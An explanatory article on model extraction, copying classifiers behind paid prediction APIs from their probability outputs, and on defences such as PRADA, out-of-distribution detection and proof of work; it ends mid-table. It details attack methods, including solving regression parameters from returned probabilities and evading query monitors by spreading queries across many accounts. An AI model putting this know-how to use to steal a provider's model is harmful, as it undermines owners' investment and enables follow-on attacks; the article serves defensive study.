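# Defending prediction services against model extraction from full probability outputs

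## What does a prediction service reveal, and what does it mean to copy the model behind it?

Model extraction means copying a machine learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without being able to see inside it. The models at risk are those behind prediction services, where a company keeps a model it has trained on its own servers and lets customers send data over the internet and receive predictions, usually for a fee per query. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on model extraction and defences against it. It traces the earliest work to 2005 and most of the literature to the years since 2016.

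Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that commercial services were vulnerable to model extraction. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a smaller machine learning company, and then copied them through the public query interface, in some cases by solving equations for the model's parameters. The copies took between 650 and 4,013 queries and matched the originals on every input tested.

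### From raw scores to a probability vector

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Suppose a service reads product reviews and sorts them into positive, neutral and negative. For each review the model computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, large or small, above or below zero. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, z₃ into probabilities:

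pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

If a review gets the logits 3, 1 and −1 for positive, neutral and negative, their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probability vector (0.8668, 0.1173, 0.0159), which has one number per class and sums to one. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave the vector unchanged, so it determines the differences between the logits but not their overall level.

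Commercial services return full probability vectors. On the reference page for *DetectSentiment*, an operation in Amazon's text analysis service, the sample response to "Today is my birthday, I am so happy." gives the label "positive" and a score for each of four classes (positive, negative, neutral and mixed), with about 0.987 on positive. The scores have sixteen or more decimal places and sum to 1. Microsoft documents a similar service with three classes, whose scores also sum to 1. In the sample response on its training page *Analyze sentiment*, which has only two decimal places, "Good morning!" gets 0.89 for positive and 0.1 for neutral, which leaves 0.01 for negative. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues compared five machine learning platforms, and all but PredictionIO already returned confidence scores with their labels.

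A service need not return everything its model computes. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, rank the possible answers by how much they give away, from a bare label to the raw logits, and expect attacks to become more effective along the way. For the review above, the possible answers look like this:

| Form of the answer | What the customer receives |
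|---|---|
| Logits | 3, 1, −1 |
| Full probability vector | positive 0.8668, neutral 0.1173, negative 0.0159 |
| Rounded vector (two decimals) | positive 0.87, neutral 0.12, negative 0.02 |
| Top-k list (here k = 2) | positive 0.8668, neutral 0.1173 |
| Label and score | positive 0.8668 |
| Top-1 label | positive |

Some of these restrictions hide less than they seem to. With three classes, a top-2 list hides nothing, because subtraction gives the missing probability. With 1,000 classes, a top-5 list omits 995 numbers, but they share only the probability left over from the first five. Rounding removes fine detail and can leave a vector that no longer sums exactly to one (the rounded one above sums to 1.01). Returning only the top-1 label, the most probable class, removes the most information, since a review scored 0.87 positive and one scored 0.40 positive get the same answer. A label-only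 attack uses only these labels, while a full-vector attack trains on or computes with the entire vector.

### What counts as a copy

The model behind the service is called the target model, and the copy is called the substitute model. To make a copy, an attacker usually collects inputs, sends them to the service, records the answers, and trains a new model to reproduce them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to shrink their own large models. Oliynyk and colleagues list other names used in the literature, including "victim", "oracle" and "mentor" for the target, and "knockoff", "clone" and "surrogate" for the substitute.

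The query budget is the number of queries that the attacker can afford or that the service allows. Either money or time can limit it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the lowest price that Google let model owners charge in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so 100,000 queries would have cost $50. Oliynyk and colleagues give the example of a service that offers 1,000 free queries a day, where an attacker who needs 3,000 and will not pay has to wait three days.

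Requiring a substitute to have the same weights as the target is too strict a test of copying, because different weights can produce identical outputs. In the common type of network whose units output zero for any negative input, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so no number of queries can distinguish the two versions. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat matching the target's output on every possible input as the most that queries can achieve. They also prove that even this would take an impractical number of queries for some specially built networks. Most attackers settle for a less exact match, and two measures describe how close it is.

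Test accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model predicts the correct label. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which substitute and target predict the same label, right or wrong; many papers call it fidelity. Take ten reviews with known correct labels and a target that gets the first eight right:

| Model | Reviews labelled correctly | Test accuracy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
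| Target | 1 to 8 | 80% | – |
| Substitute A | 3 to 10 | 80% | 60% |
| Substitute B | 2 to 8 | 70% | 90% |

Substitute A is as accurate as the target but makes different mistakes, so the two give the same label on only six reviews. Substitute B is less accurate but copies the target more closely, because it repeats the target's errors on reviews 9 and 10. The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree, because their agreement rate is at least the sum of their accuracies minus one. Two models that are each 95% accurate must therefore agree on at least 90% of the test inputs.

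A substitute's accuracy is often close to its rate of agreement with the original model. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, their substitute reached 53.35% accuracy and 53.61% agreement using 250 queries, and 86.51% accuracy and 87.37% agreement using 4,000.

Agreement also depends heavily on the test inputs. In another of their experiments, on small images of clothing, the substitutes started from the same random initial weights as the target and saw the training data in the same order. Agreement was 93.7% on ordinary test images but only 65.7% on random noise. An agreement figure therefore means little unless we know the test inputs, and it can be below 100% even when the copying has gone about as well as training allows.

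Agreement also does not measure whether the probabilities match. A substitute that gave the review above probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would choose the same label as the target, but with far less confidence. Tramèr and colleagues compare whole vectors using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries. It is 0 for identical vectors, 1 for vectors with no overlap, and 0.47 in this example.

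### What attackers want and what honest users need

The most obvious motive is to have the model without paying for it. A customer with a working substitute can stop buying predictions, and a competitor can offer the same service without paying to collect data and train a model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this threatens the business of providers that recover the cost of training by charging per query. Such an attacker cares about test accuracy rather than agreement with the target, so Substitute A would serve perfectly well.

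Other attackers want the substitute so they can prepare attacks on the target. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Such inputs are easier to craft with access to a model's internals, and those that fool a substitute often fool the target too. A sender of spam or malware can therefore test messages privately on a copy of the filter and send the real service only those likely to pass. For this purpose, the substitute's agreement with the target matters more than its accuracy, particularly on the unusual inputs the attacker plans to use.

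A substitute can also help an attacker learn about the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a given record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set. The attack relies on differences in how a model responds to examples it has and has not seen, so it benefits from a substitute that reproduces the target's confidence as well as its labels. A few kinds of model store some of their training examples in their parameters, so whoever extracts the model also gets information about those examples. In its guidance on attacks against machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes extraction as often a step toward other attacks.

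How well a defence works depends on which of these aims the attacker has. A defence that lowers the substitute's agreement with the original model but leaves the substitute accurate does little to prevent theft, even if it protects a spam filter well.

The defender's customers send queries through the same interface as the attacker. They need the label to be right at least as often as it was before the defence was added, and many also need the probabilities. AWS suggests that its customers use the scores to decide whether a detection is accurate enough for their application. A shop might let software answer any review scored above 0.95 and pass the rest to staff. If the service adds noise to the scores, some reviews will be routed wrongly. If it returns only labels, the shop cannot set a threshold. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025)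 lists this trade-off between protecting the model and maintaining the quality of the service among the main difficulties of defence. A fair test of any defence has to report both the protection it gives and its effect on service quality.

### Differential privacy and the item it protects

One family of defences borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that statisticians and computer scientists developed for releasing facts about a group without exposing its members. It applies to procedures that involve chance. Let M be such a procedure, and let D and D′ be two possible inputs to it that differ only in the item to be protected, for example two databases that are the same except for one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

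Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Any output an observer sees would therefore have been almost as likely if the protected item had been different. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. At ε = 0, the output carries no information about the item. The probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. An observer who initially considers D and D′ equally likely can become at most 73% sure after one output at ε = 1, but more than 99% sure at ε = 5. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. Values used in practice can be large. NIST gives 19.61 for the 2020 US census, and at that value the formal bound alone rules out very little.

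Randomised response, a survey method for embarrassing questions, is the simplest example of differential privacy. A researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes and has each of them flip a coin in private. On tails, the person answers truthfully. On heads, the person flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4, so a "yes" does not prove that the person cheated. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so the method is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

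The researcher can still estimate the share of respondents who have cheated. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 350 people in 1,000 say "yes", the estimate for p is 20%. The noise obscures whether any one person cheated but largely cancels out over the group, which suits a survey. It is less clear that this kind of noise would help a model owner, because a copier wants the general pattern of the answers and has little interest in any one of them.

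Repeating the question weakens the protection. If the researcher asked the same person 100 times, with fresh coins each time, about 75 "yes" answers would point to a cheat and about 25 to an honest taxpayer. In the theory, the epsilons add up, so 100 answers at ln 3 each give a total of about 110, which is too high for any meaningful protection.

Differential privacy protects only the item in which D and D′ differ. In the survey, that item is one person's true answer. When developers train a model with differential privacy, the item is usually one record in the training data, and the guarantee limits what the finished model can reveal about that record. This does not make the model harder to copy. NIST says that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction because its purpose is to protect the training data, not the model. A claim that a prediction service is differentially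 private is therefore unclear unless it specifies which item the guarantee covers.

Boundary differential privacy is a defence against extraction that randomises the predicted label, much as the coin randomises a survey answer. It does this only for inputs close to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the label changes. But many services return more than a label. Suppose the noise changed the label of the review above from positive to neutral while the response still contained the probabilities 0.8668, 0.1173 and 0.0159. An attacker who reads the whole vector could recover the original label by finding the largest probability.

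## How do attackers copy a model with public images and text, and can the service notice?

An attacker who wants to train a substitute needs inputs to send to the service. Inputs resembling the target's training data would be the most useful, but the owner keeps that data private, and similar data, such as medical scans, can be hard to collect. Researchers have therefore tried inputs that are easier to get: random noise, altered copies of a few real examples, public photographs and text unrelated to the task, and images that another model generates. The source affects how closely the substitute copies the target, how many queries the attacker has to pay for, and how easily the service can notice the attack.

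### Random noise

The easiest input to produce is noise, which for an image classifier means setting every pixel to a random value. This works on simple models, and Tramèr and colleagues used random inputs in many of their attacks, but it fails on deep networks, which have many layers. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) sent 100,000 noise images to a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a substitute on the labels. The substitute agreed with the target on only 10.62% of the test images, about the same as a program that always gave one answer would on ten equally common classes.

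The attack fails because the target assigns almost all noise images to one class. Pal and colleagues' *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* (2020) reports that the target labelled 98.4% of them "frog", 1.4% "deer" and 0.1% "bird", and practically none as any of the other seven classes. The substitute's training set therefore contains almost no images labelled "truck" or "ship", and sending more noise would mostly add more images labelled "frog". Similarly, a target trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, labelled 96.0% of the noise as a 6.

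### Altered copies of real examples

Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started from a few real examples of the task and made the rest by altering them. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, explain the procedure. The attacker sends the examples to the target, trains a first substitute on the answers, and then makes an altered copy of each image x:

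x′ = x + λ × sign(∇ₓL(x, c))

Here c is the label the target gave x, and L is the substitute's error on that label. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the error. The formula shifts every pixel by the same amount, λ, in whichever direction makes the substitute less sure of the label, which tends to move the image towards the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues set λ to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The attacker sends the altered copies to the target, retrains the substitute and repeats.

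Each round doubles the number of images. When Juuti and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, ten images of each digit, or 100 in all, grew to 102,400 after ten rounds, and the substitute reached 95.1% agreement. Their own variant, which alters images in more varied directions and in larger steps, reached 97.9%. The original attack did poorly on GTSRB, a set of German road sign images in 43 classes, and their methods improved agreement there by 46 percentage points.

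Papernot and colleagues wanted a substitute to help them prepare adversarial inputs, not to replace the service. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that substitutes made this way are much less accurate than others, because the queries are meant to trace the decision boundary. The attack also needs some real examples of the task, and for a specialised task even ten per class may be hard to find.

### Public photographs

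Public natural data means real images or text from public sources, unrelated to the target's task. Attackers can use it to copy a classifier because the classifier returns probabilities for its own classes whatever the input. For example, a bird classifier given a photograph of a bus still returns a probability for every species. Photographs are also far more varied than noise, so the outputs cover more of the classes.

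In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) collected about 3.4 million photographs from two public collections, ImageNet and Microsoft COCO. They replaced the original labels with the target's and trained substitutes for classifiers of facial expressions, everyday objects, and pedestrian crossings in satellite images. With unrelated photographs alone, each substitute reached at least 93.7% of its target's performance, so a copy of a target that was 90% accurate would be at least 84% accurate. Adding unlabelled images from the task itself raised the minimum to 98.6% of the target's performance. Their copy of Microsoft's commercial emotion recognition service reached at least 97.3% of the original's performance.

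Correia-Silva and colleagues did not work within a query budget. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the 2016 price from the previous section, 3.4 million queries would cost about $1,700. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried to use fewer queries and trained on whole probability vectors. Their attacker does not know the target's training data, its architecture or even what its classes mean. One of their targets recognised 200 bird species, only 1% of which were also ImageNet classes. Another graded diabetic eye disease and shared no classes with ImageNet. The substitute starts as a network already trained on ImageNet. Orekondy and colleagues report that a reasonable copy of a popular image analysis service cost as little as $30.

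Choosing photographs at random can waste queries, for example by sending a bird classifier too many photographs of dogs. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive strategy that uses the categories of the public photographs. It scores an answer higher if the top probability is well above the second, if recent answers cover a variety of classes, and if the attacker's current substitute model predicted the answer badly. The attacker then draws more photographs from the categories with above-average scores.

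Atli and colleagues repeated the attack on other targets in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019). According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), they found it worked well even when the substitute had a different architecture, provided that both models had started from pre-trained networks. The attack may therefore succeed partly because of what the two models already had in common. Knockoff Nets is still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two attacks.

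### Generated images

An attacker with no data can train a generator, a model that turns random numbers into images. MAZE and DFME are two such attacks. The generator produces a batch of images, the target and the substitute both classify them, and the attacker adjusts the substitute to match the target more closely. The attacker also adjusts the generator so that the two models disagree more on its next images.

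To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how the target's answer would change if an image changed slightly. Without access to the target's internals, the attacker can only find this out by sending more queries. MAZE and DFME need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, every million costs $500, so an attacker who can use public photographs has little reason to pay for a generator's queries.

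### How ActiveThief chooses its queries

There are far more public photographs than most attackers can send, so they have to choose which ones to use. In theory, choosing well can greatly reduce the number of queries. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, compare extraction to active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Their simplest example is a model that outputs −1 for numbers below a threshold and +1 for numbers above it. Finding the threshold to within one part in 1,000 takes on the order of 1,000 random queries. Binary search, which halves the remaining interval each time, needs about ten.

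ActiveThief, the attack by Pal and colleagues, applies this idea to deep networks and public data. It has five steps:

1. Pick a random starting set of public images.
2. Send the new images to the target and record its answers.
3. Train a substitute from scratch on all the answers collected so far.
4. Run the remaining public images through the substitute, which gives an approximate probability vector for each one without using any queries.
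5. Use these vectors to choose the next batch, and return to step 2.

The pseudocode in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows how the attacker divides 30,000 queries. The attacker uses 6,000 on images for checking the substitute during training, 3,000 on the starting set, and the other 21,000 on ten batches of 2,100. Step 5 uses the substitute's vectors, so the attacker can choose images this way even if the target returns only labels.

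Pal and colleagues compared random choice with four selection rules. The uncertainty rule picks the images whose vectors have the highest entropy:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The review from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.8668, 0.1173 and 0.0159, has an entropy of 0.44 using natural logarithms, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. This rule can waste queries on many similar images that are uncertain in the same way.

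The K-center rule picks images whose vectors differ from those of the images already sent. For each candidate n, the attacker finds the squared distance to the closest image m already sent, and then picks the candidate for which this distance is largest:

next image = arg maxₙ minₘ ‖pₙ − pₘ‖²

The chosen image then counts as sent, and the attacker repeats the calculation. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and the attacker has already sent image P, with the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0), and image Q, with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The attacker can afford to send two of four candidates:

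| Candidate | Vector | Squared distance to P | Squared distance to Q | Smaller of the two | Smallest after sending C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| C | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 1.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 | – |
| D | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The squared distance from C to Q, for example, is (0.1 − 0.1)² + (0.2 − 0.8)² + (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.72. C is the furthest from its closest neighbour, so the attacker sends it first. B was the next furthest, but it is so close to C that its value drops to 0.02, so the attacker sends D next. The uncertainty rule would have picked D and B, which have the highest entropies (1.05 and 0.95).

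A third rule uses DeepFool, a method for finding a very small change that makes a classifier switch labels. In a two-class model where the sign of a score f(x) decides the class, each DeepFool step changes the image by

δ = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

This change would bring the score to zero if the score kept changing at its current rate. The attacker repeats the steps until the label switches, then calculates α = ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original image and x̂ is the altered one. The attacker picks the images with the smallest α, which are closest to the substitute's decision boundary, and sends only the original images to the target.

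DeepFool can pick many similar images near the same part of the boundary, and K-center can pick images that are unusual but easy to classify. The combined rule uses DeepFool to make a shortlist as long as the whole query budget, and K-center to choose each batch from it. The table compares the combined rule with random choice and with noise. The figures are percentages of agreement from attacks that used only labels (agreement is higher with probabilities):

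| Target's task | 100,000 noise images | 30,000 random photographs | 30,000 photographs chosen by the combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20.56 | 97.36 | 98.18 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 17.55 | 71.57 | 83.38 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10.62 | 76.82 | 78.36 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 45.53 | 83.84 | 86.71 |

Most of the improvement comes from using real photographs. On CIFAR-10, random photographs beat noise by 66 percentage points with less than a third of the queries, and the combined rule added only 1.5 points. The rule did worse than random choice at budgets of 10,000 (61.52% against 63.75%) and 25,000 (74.23% against 75.33%). On clothing, it added almost 12 points, so the rule's benefit depends heavily on the task.

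Some of these differences are probably due to chance. In one text experiment that used randomly chosen sentences, agreement fell from 78.79% to 74.70% when the query budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000. Sending more queries is a more dependable way to improve the substitute. On CIFAR-10 with random photographs, raising the budget from 10,000 to 30,000 added 13 points.

To copy text classifiers, Pal and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia instead of photographs and left out DeepFool, which is hard to adapt to text. With 30,000 sentences chosen by K-center, their substitutes agreed with classifiers of film reviews and news 82.90% to 85.96% of the time.

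Attackers can also use substitutes trained on public photographs to prepare adversarial inputs. Pal and colleagues altered test images to fool a substitute and then tried them on the target. When the substitute came from the combined rule, the target misclassified 53.08% of the altered digits, 84.30% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 93.34% of the road signs. The rates were lower with substitutes from the Papernot attack (40.28%, 82.61% and 84.83%), although that attack used a similar number of queries and started from real examples of the task.

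### Detecting unnatural patterns in the queries

A service can record what each customer sends and look for signs of copying. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed along with their own attacks, looks at the distances between a customer's queries. For each new image, it finds the distance to the closest earlier image with the same predicted label:

dᵢ = min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, taken over earlier images j with the same label as i

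To save memory, PRADA measures the distance from each new image to only a selection of the earlier ones. Juuti and colleagues found that for ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The Papernot attack shifts each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.1, so an altered copy is up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from its original. Many copies at nearly the same distance create a spike in the distribution.

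Once a customer has sent more than 100 queries, PRADA applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard way to score from 0 to 1 how closely data follow a normal distribution. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, PRADA raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.96, it detected the Papernot attack on MNIST after 120 queries, only 20 of which were altered images. It raised no false alarms for simulated honest customers.

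The right threshold depends on what honest customers send. On road signs, PRADA missed one of Juuti and colleagues' own attacks at thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90, but caught it at 0.94. However, a self-driving car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, so it sends clusters of similar images. At 0.94, PRADA raised many false alarms on such queries.

PRADA also relies on attackers altering their images, which ActiveThief does not do. Pal and colleagues tested PRADA against ActiveThief and the Papernot attack, with a threshold of 0.9. PRADA stopped the Papernot attack after 210 queries on MNIST, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on road signs. It did not detect ActiveThief after 30,000 queries, because the distances between natural photographs stayed close to a bell curve.

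Even an attacker who alters images could hide the spike by adding dummy queries that fill in the rest of the curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this would take three to ten times as many dummy queries as the attack itself uses. One attack of 1,600 queries on MNIST would need at least 14,274 more. Suitable dummy images are also hard to find, and the four simple methods they tried all failed.

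Opening more accounts is an easier way to evade PRADA. PRADA examines each account separately and tests only those with more than 100 queries, so an attacker with 300 accounts could send 30,000 queries without being tested. PRADA remains useful against someone who sends altered images from one account. It also uses little memory, at most about 30 megabytes per customer in the image tests.

### Flagging inputs unrelated to the task

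A service can also check what the inputs show. A bird classifier should mostly receive pictures of birds, so a customer who sends thousands of photographs of buses and furniture looks suspicious. To detect such out-of-distribution inputs, the service can check whether the target model's top probability is unusually low, or use a second classifier trained to separate task images from others. It can then block the customer or, in a defence called adaptive misinformation, return misleading answers.

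This kind of detector should work best when an attacker sends randomly chosen photographs to a specialised service, because few honest customers would send a picture of a bus to a service that grades eye disease. Atli and colleagues proposed a detector to separate Knockoff Nets queries from ordinary ones, but also found that a more realistic attacker could evade the known defences.

Such a detector cannot spot an attacker who queries with data from the task. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), most existing defences assume that the attacker's queries are out of distribution. This assumption is often unrealistic. Correia-Silva and colleagues got their best copies by adding unlabelled images from the task. In the 2026 experiments in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, the attacker receives 20% of the same dataset that supplies the target's training data. Anyone can find suitable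 inputs online for a classifier of product reviews or everyday objects. Even without task data, an attacker can favour photographs that the target classifies confidently, as the adaptive version of Knockoff Nets does. These are less likely to trigger a detector that looks for low confidence.

Honest customers send unusual inputs too, such as blurred photographs or road signs from another country. Juuti and colleagues warn that detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data may raise many false alarms. A service therefore has to tolerate some unusual inputs from every customer, and an attacker can send more of them by opening more accounts. If the service allowed 50 per account, an attacker with 600 accounts could send 30,000. Providers can make this harder by checking identities or linking accounts that share payment details.

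The detector still forces an attacker to find either many accounts or data that resembles the task, which may be a serious obstacle for medical scans. *MISLEADER* does not assume that an attacker's queries are out-of-distribution, and instead uses an ensemble of distilled models to try to make the model itself harder to copy.

### Making suspicious queries more expensive

A service that is unsure about a customer can make copying take more computation instead of blocking the customer. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes that customers solve a computational puzzle before they receive each answer. In a typical puzzle, the customer's computer searches by trial and error for a number that produces a code starting with a certain number of zeros. The solution takes work to find but almost none to check, and each extra binary zero doubles the expected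 work. The service sets the difficulty according to how much information the queries appear to reveal about the model, so ordinary customers get easy puzzles and suspected copiers get hard ones.

With proof of work, customers still receive the target's original labels and probabilities. A false alarm makes an honest customer do some extra computing, which is much less harmful than a wrong answer or a closed account. But the service still has to distinguish suspicious queries from ordinary ones. An attacker whose queries resemble those of honest customers gets the same easy puzzles, and a well-funded attacker can pay for the computing needed to solve hard ones. Extra accounts help the attacker if the difficulty depends on each account's history, but not if it depends only on the query. Proof of work is most useful against attacks that need very large numbers of unusual queries, such as data-free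 attacks.

### Can better monitoring solve the problem?

An observational defence examines a customer's queries and decides whether they come from an attacker. Ideally, it would let honest customers use the service freely and stop anyone trying to copy the model. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) proved that, for models equivalent to decision trees of moderate size, no such defence that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee both. The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard, as cryptographers believe.

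Karchmer's proof constructs attacks that learn the model from the service's answers but that no efficient test can distinguish from honest use. ActiveThief evaded PRADA, and a better detector might catch it, but Karchmer's attacks would get past any efficient detector that honest customers could tolerate. The theorem does not establish that every image classifier is vulnerable to such attacks, and detectors can still catch attackers who are careless or use known methods. But a provider whose monitoring has raised no alarms cannot be sure that nobody has copied the model.

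## What does the full probability vector give an attacker that the label does not?

A service that cannot reliably tell copiers from customers can return less information to everyone, such as only the top-1 label. How much this hinders copying depends on the model. If the model is simple, an attacker who sees probabilities can calculate its parameters from a few dozen queries. If it is a deep network, probabilities make each query more useful for training a substitute, but an attacker who sees only labels can often compensate by sending more queries.

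### Solving for the parameters of simple models

Logistic regression is a common model for choosing between two classes. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p. Reversing the last step gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The left side is called the log-odds. The attacker chooses the features x and sees p, so only the weights and b are unknown, and each query gives one linear equation in them. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them.

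Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that a borrower will default from the borrower's debt and income, both in units of $10,000. The attacker asks about three invented borrowers:

| Debt | Income | Returned probability of default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4502 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |

The first row gives b = −1. Adding one unit of debt raises the log-odds by 0.8, so the weight on debt is 0.8. Adding one unit of income lowers them by 0.5, so the weight on income is −0.5. The attacker can now calculate the model's answer for any borrower. If the third query had been about a borrower with two units of debt and no income, the attacker could not have calculated the weight on income.

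An attacker who saw only labels would have learned much less, because all three borrowers get the label "will repay". This attacker would have to search for points where the label changes. For a borrower with no income, a binary search of about ten queries would find that the label changes at a debt of 1.25, and for an income of 1, a second search would find that it changes at 1.875. These two points determine the decision boundary but not the weights, because multiplying both weights and b by ten would leave every label unchanged while lowering the first borrower's probability of default from 0.27 to 0.00005.

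Tramèr and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on models that they had trained on small datasets. The table gives average query counts:

| Target model | Queries with probabilities | Agreement | Queries with labels only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.16% |

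Softmax regression extends logistic regression to several classes, each with its own weights. The log of the ratio between any two of its probabilities is also linear in the features. The label-only figures for both regressions come from adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, queries the service with inputs near the substitute's decision boundary, and retrains the substitute on the answers. An older label-only method by Lowd and Meek, which searches for the boundary as in the loan example, needed about 2,050 queries for logistic regression.

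Hiding the probabilities made softmax regression 100 times more expensive to copy, but at $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the cost only rose from 13 cents to $13. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that label-only attacks could still appeal to someone with a lot to gain, such as an intruder trying to evade a detection system.

Decision trees need a different attack. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether the borrower's income is above $40,000, and all inputs that reach the same endpoint get the same label and confidence score. If each endpoint has a different score, the attacker can tell from the score which endpoint an input reached. The attacker can then find the tests by changing one feature at a time and searching for the values at which the score changes. On BigML, customers could leave features blank, which made the attack easier. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a tree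 with 318 endpoints, all with different scores, in 29,609 queries with blanks and 101,057 without. In another tree, 193 endpoints shared only 28 different scores, and without blanks the copy agreed with the target on only 92.45% of the test inputs.

### What rounding removes

A service can round the probabilities it returns. In the loan example, rounding to two decimals gives 0.27, 0.45 and 0.18. From these, the attacker would calculate b = −0.99 and weights of 0.79 and −0.52, all close to the true values. The errors are larger for probabilities near 0 or 1. A returned 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the log-odds could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3, while a returned 0.50 means they are within 0.02 of zero. The attacker can reduce the errors by choosing inputs with probabilities near 0.5, or by sending extra queries and fitting one set of parameters to all the answers.

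Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding a softmax regression model's scores to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack, and BigML already returned only five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than adaptive retraining on labels alone. For some decision trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack because more leaves then shared a score. For two of the trees, the attack weakened only when scores were rounded to two decimals. So rounding protects some trees fairly well but does little for regression models. These tests did not cover deep networks.

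### Why probabilities help to train a deep network

A deep network has too many parameters for an attacker to solve for them in this way, so attackers usually train a substitute instead. Suppose the target returns the probabilities y₁, …, y_K for an input, and the substitute currently gives q₁, …, q_K, which softmax computes from its logits z₁, …, z_K. The usual measure of the substitute's error is the cross-entropy:

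L = −Σₖ yₖ log qₖ

By the definition of softmax, log qₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The returned probabilities sum to one, so

L = −Σₖ yₖzₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to one logit zᵢ gives −yᵢ from the first term and exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is qᵢ, from the second:

∂L/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − yᵢ

For every class, then, the gradient is the substitute's probability minus the returned one. Training lowers a logit when this difference is positive and raises it when it is negative. An attacker who has only the label uses 1 for the predicted class and 0 for all the others. Take the product review from the first section, which the target scores at 0.8668 for positive, and suppose the substitute's first guess is poor:

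| Class | Target | Substitute | Gradient from the full vector | Gradient from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8668 | 0.6 | −0.2668 | −0.4 |
| Neutral | 0.1173 | 0.1 | −0.0173 | +0.1 |
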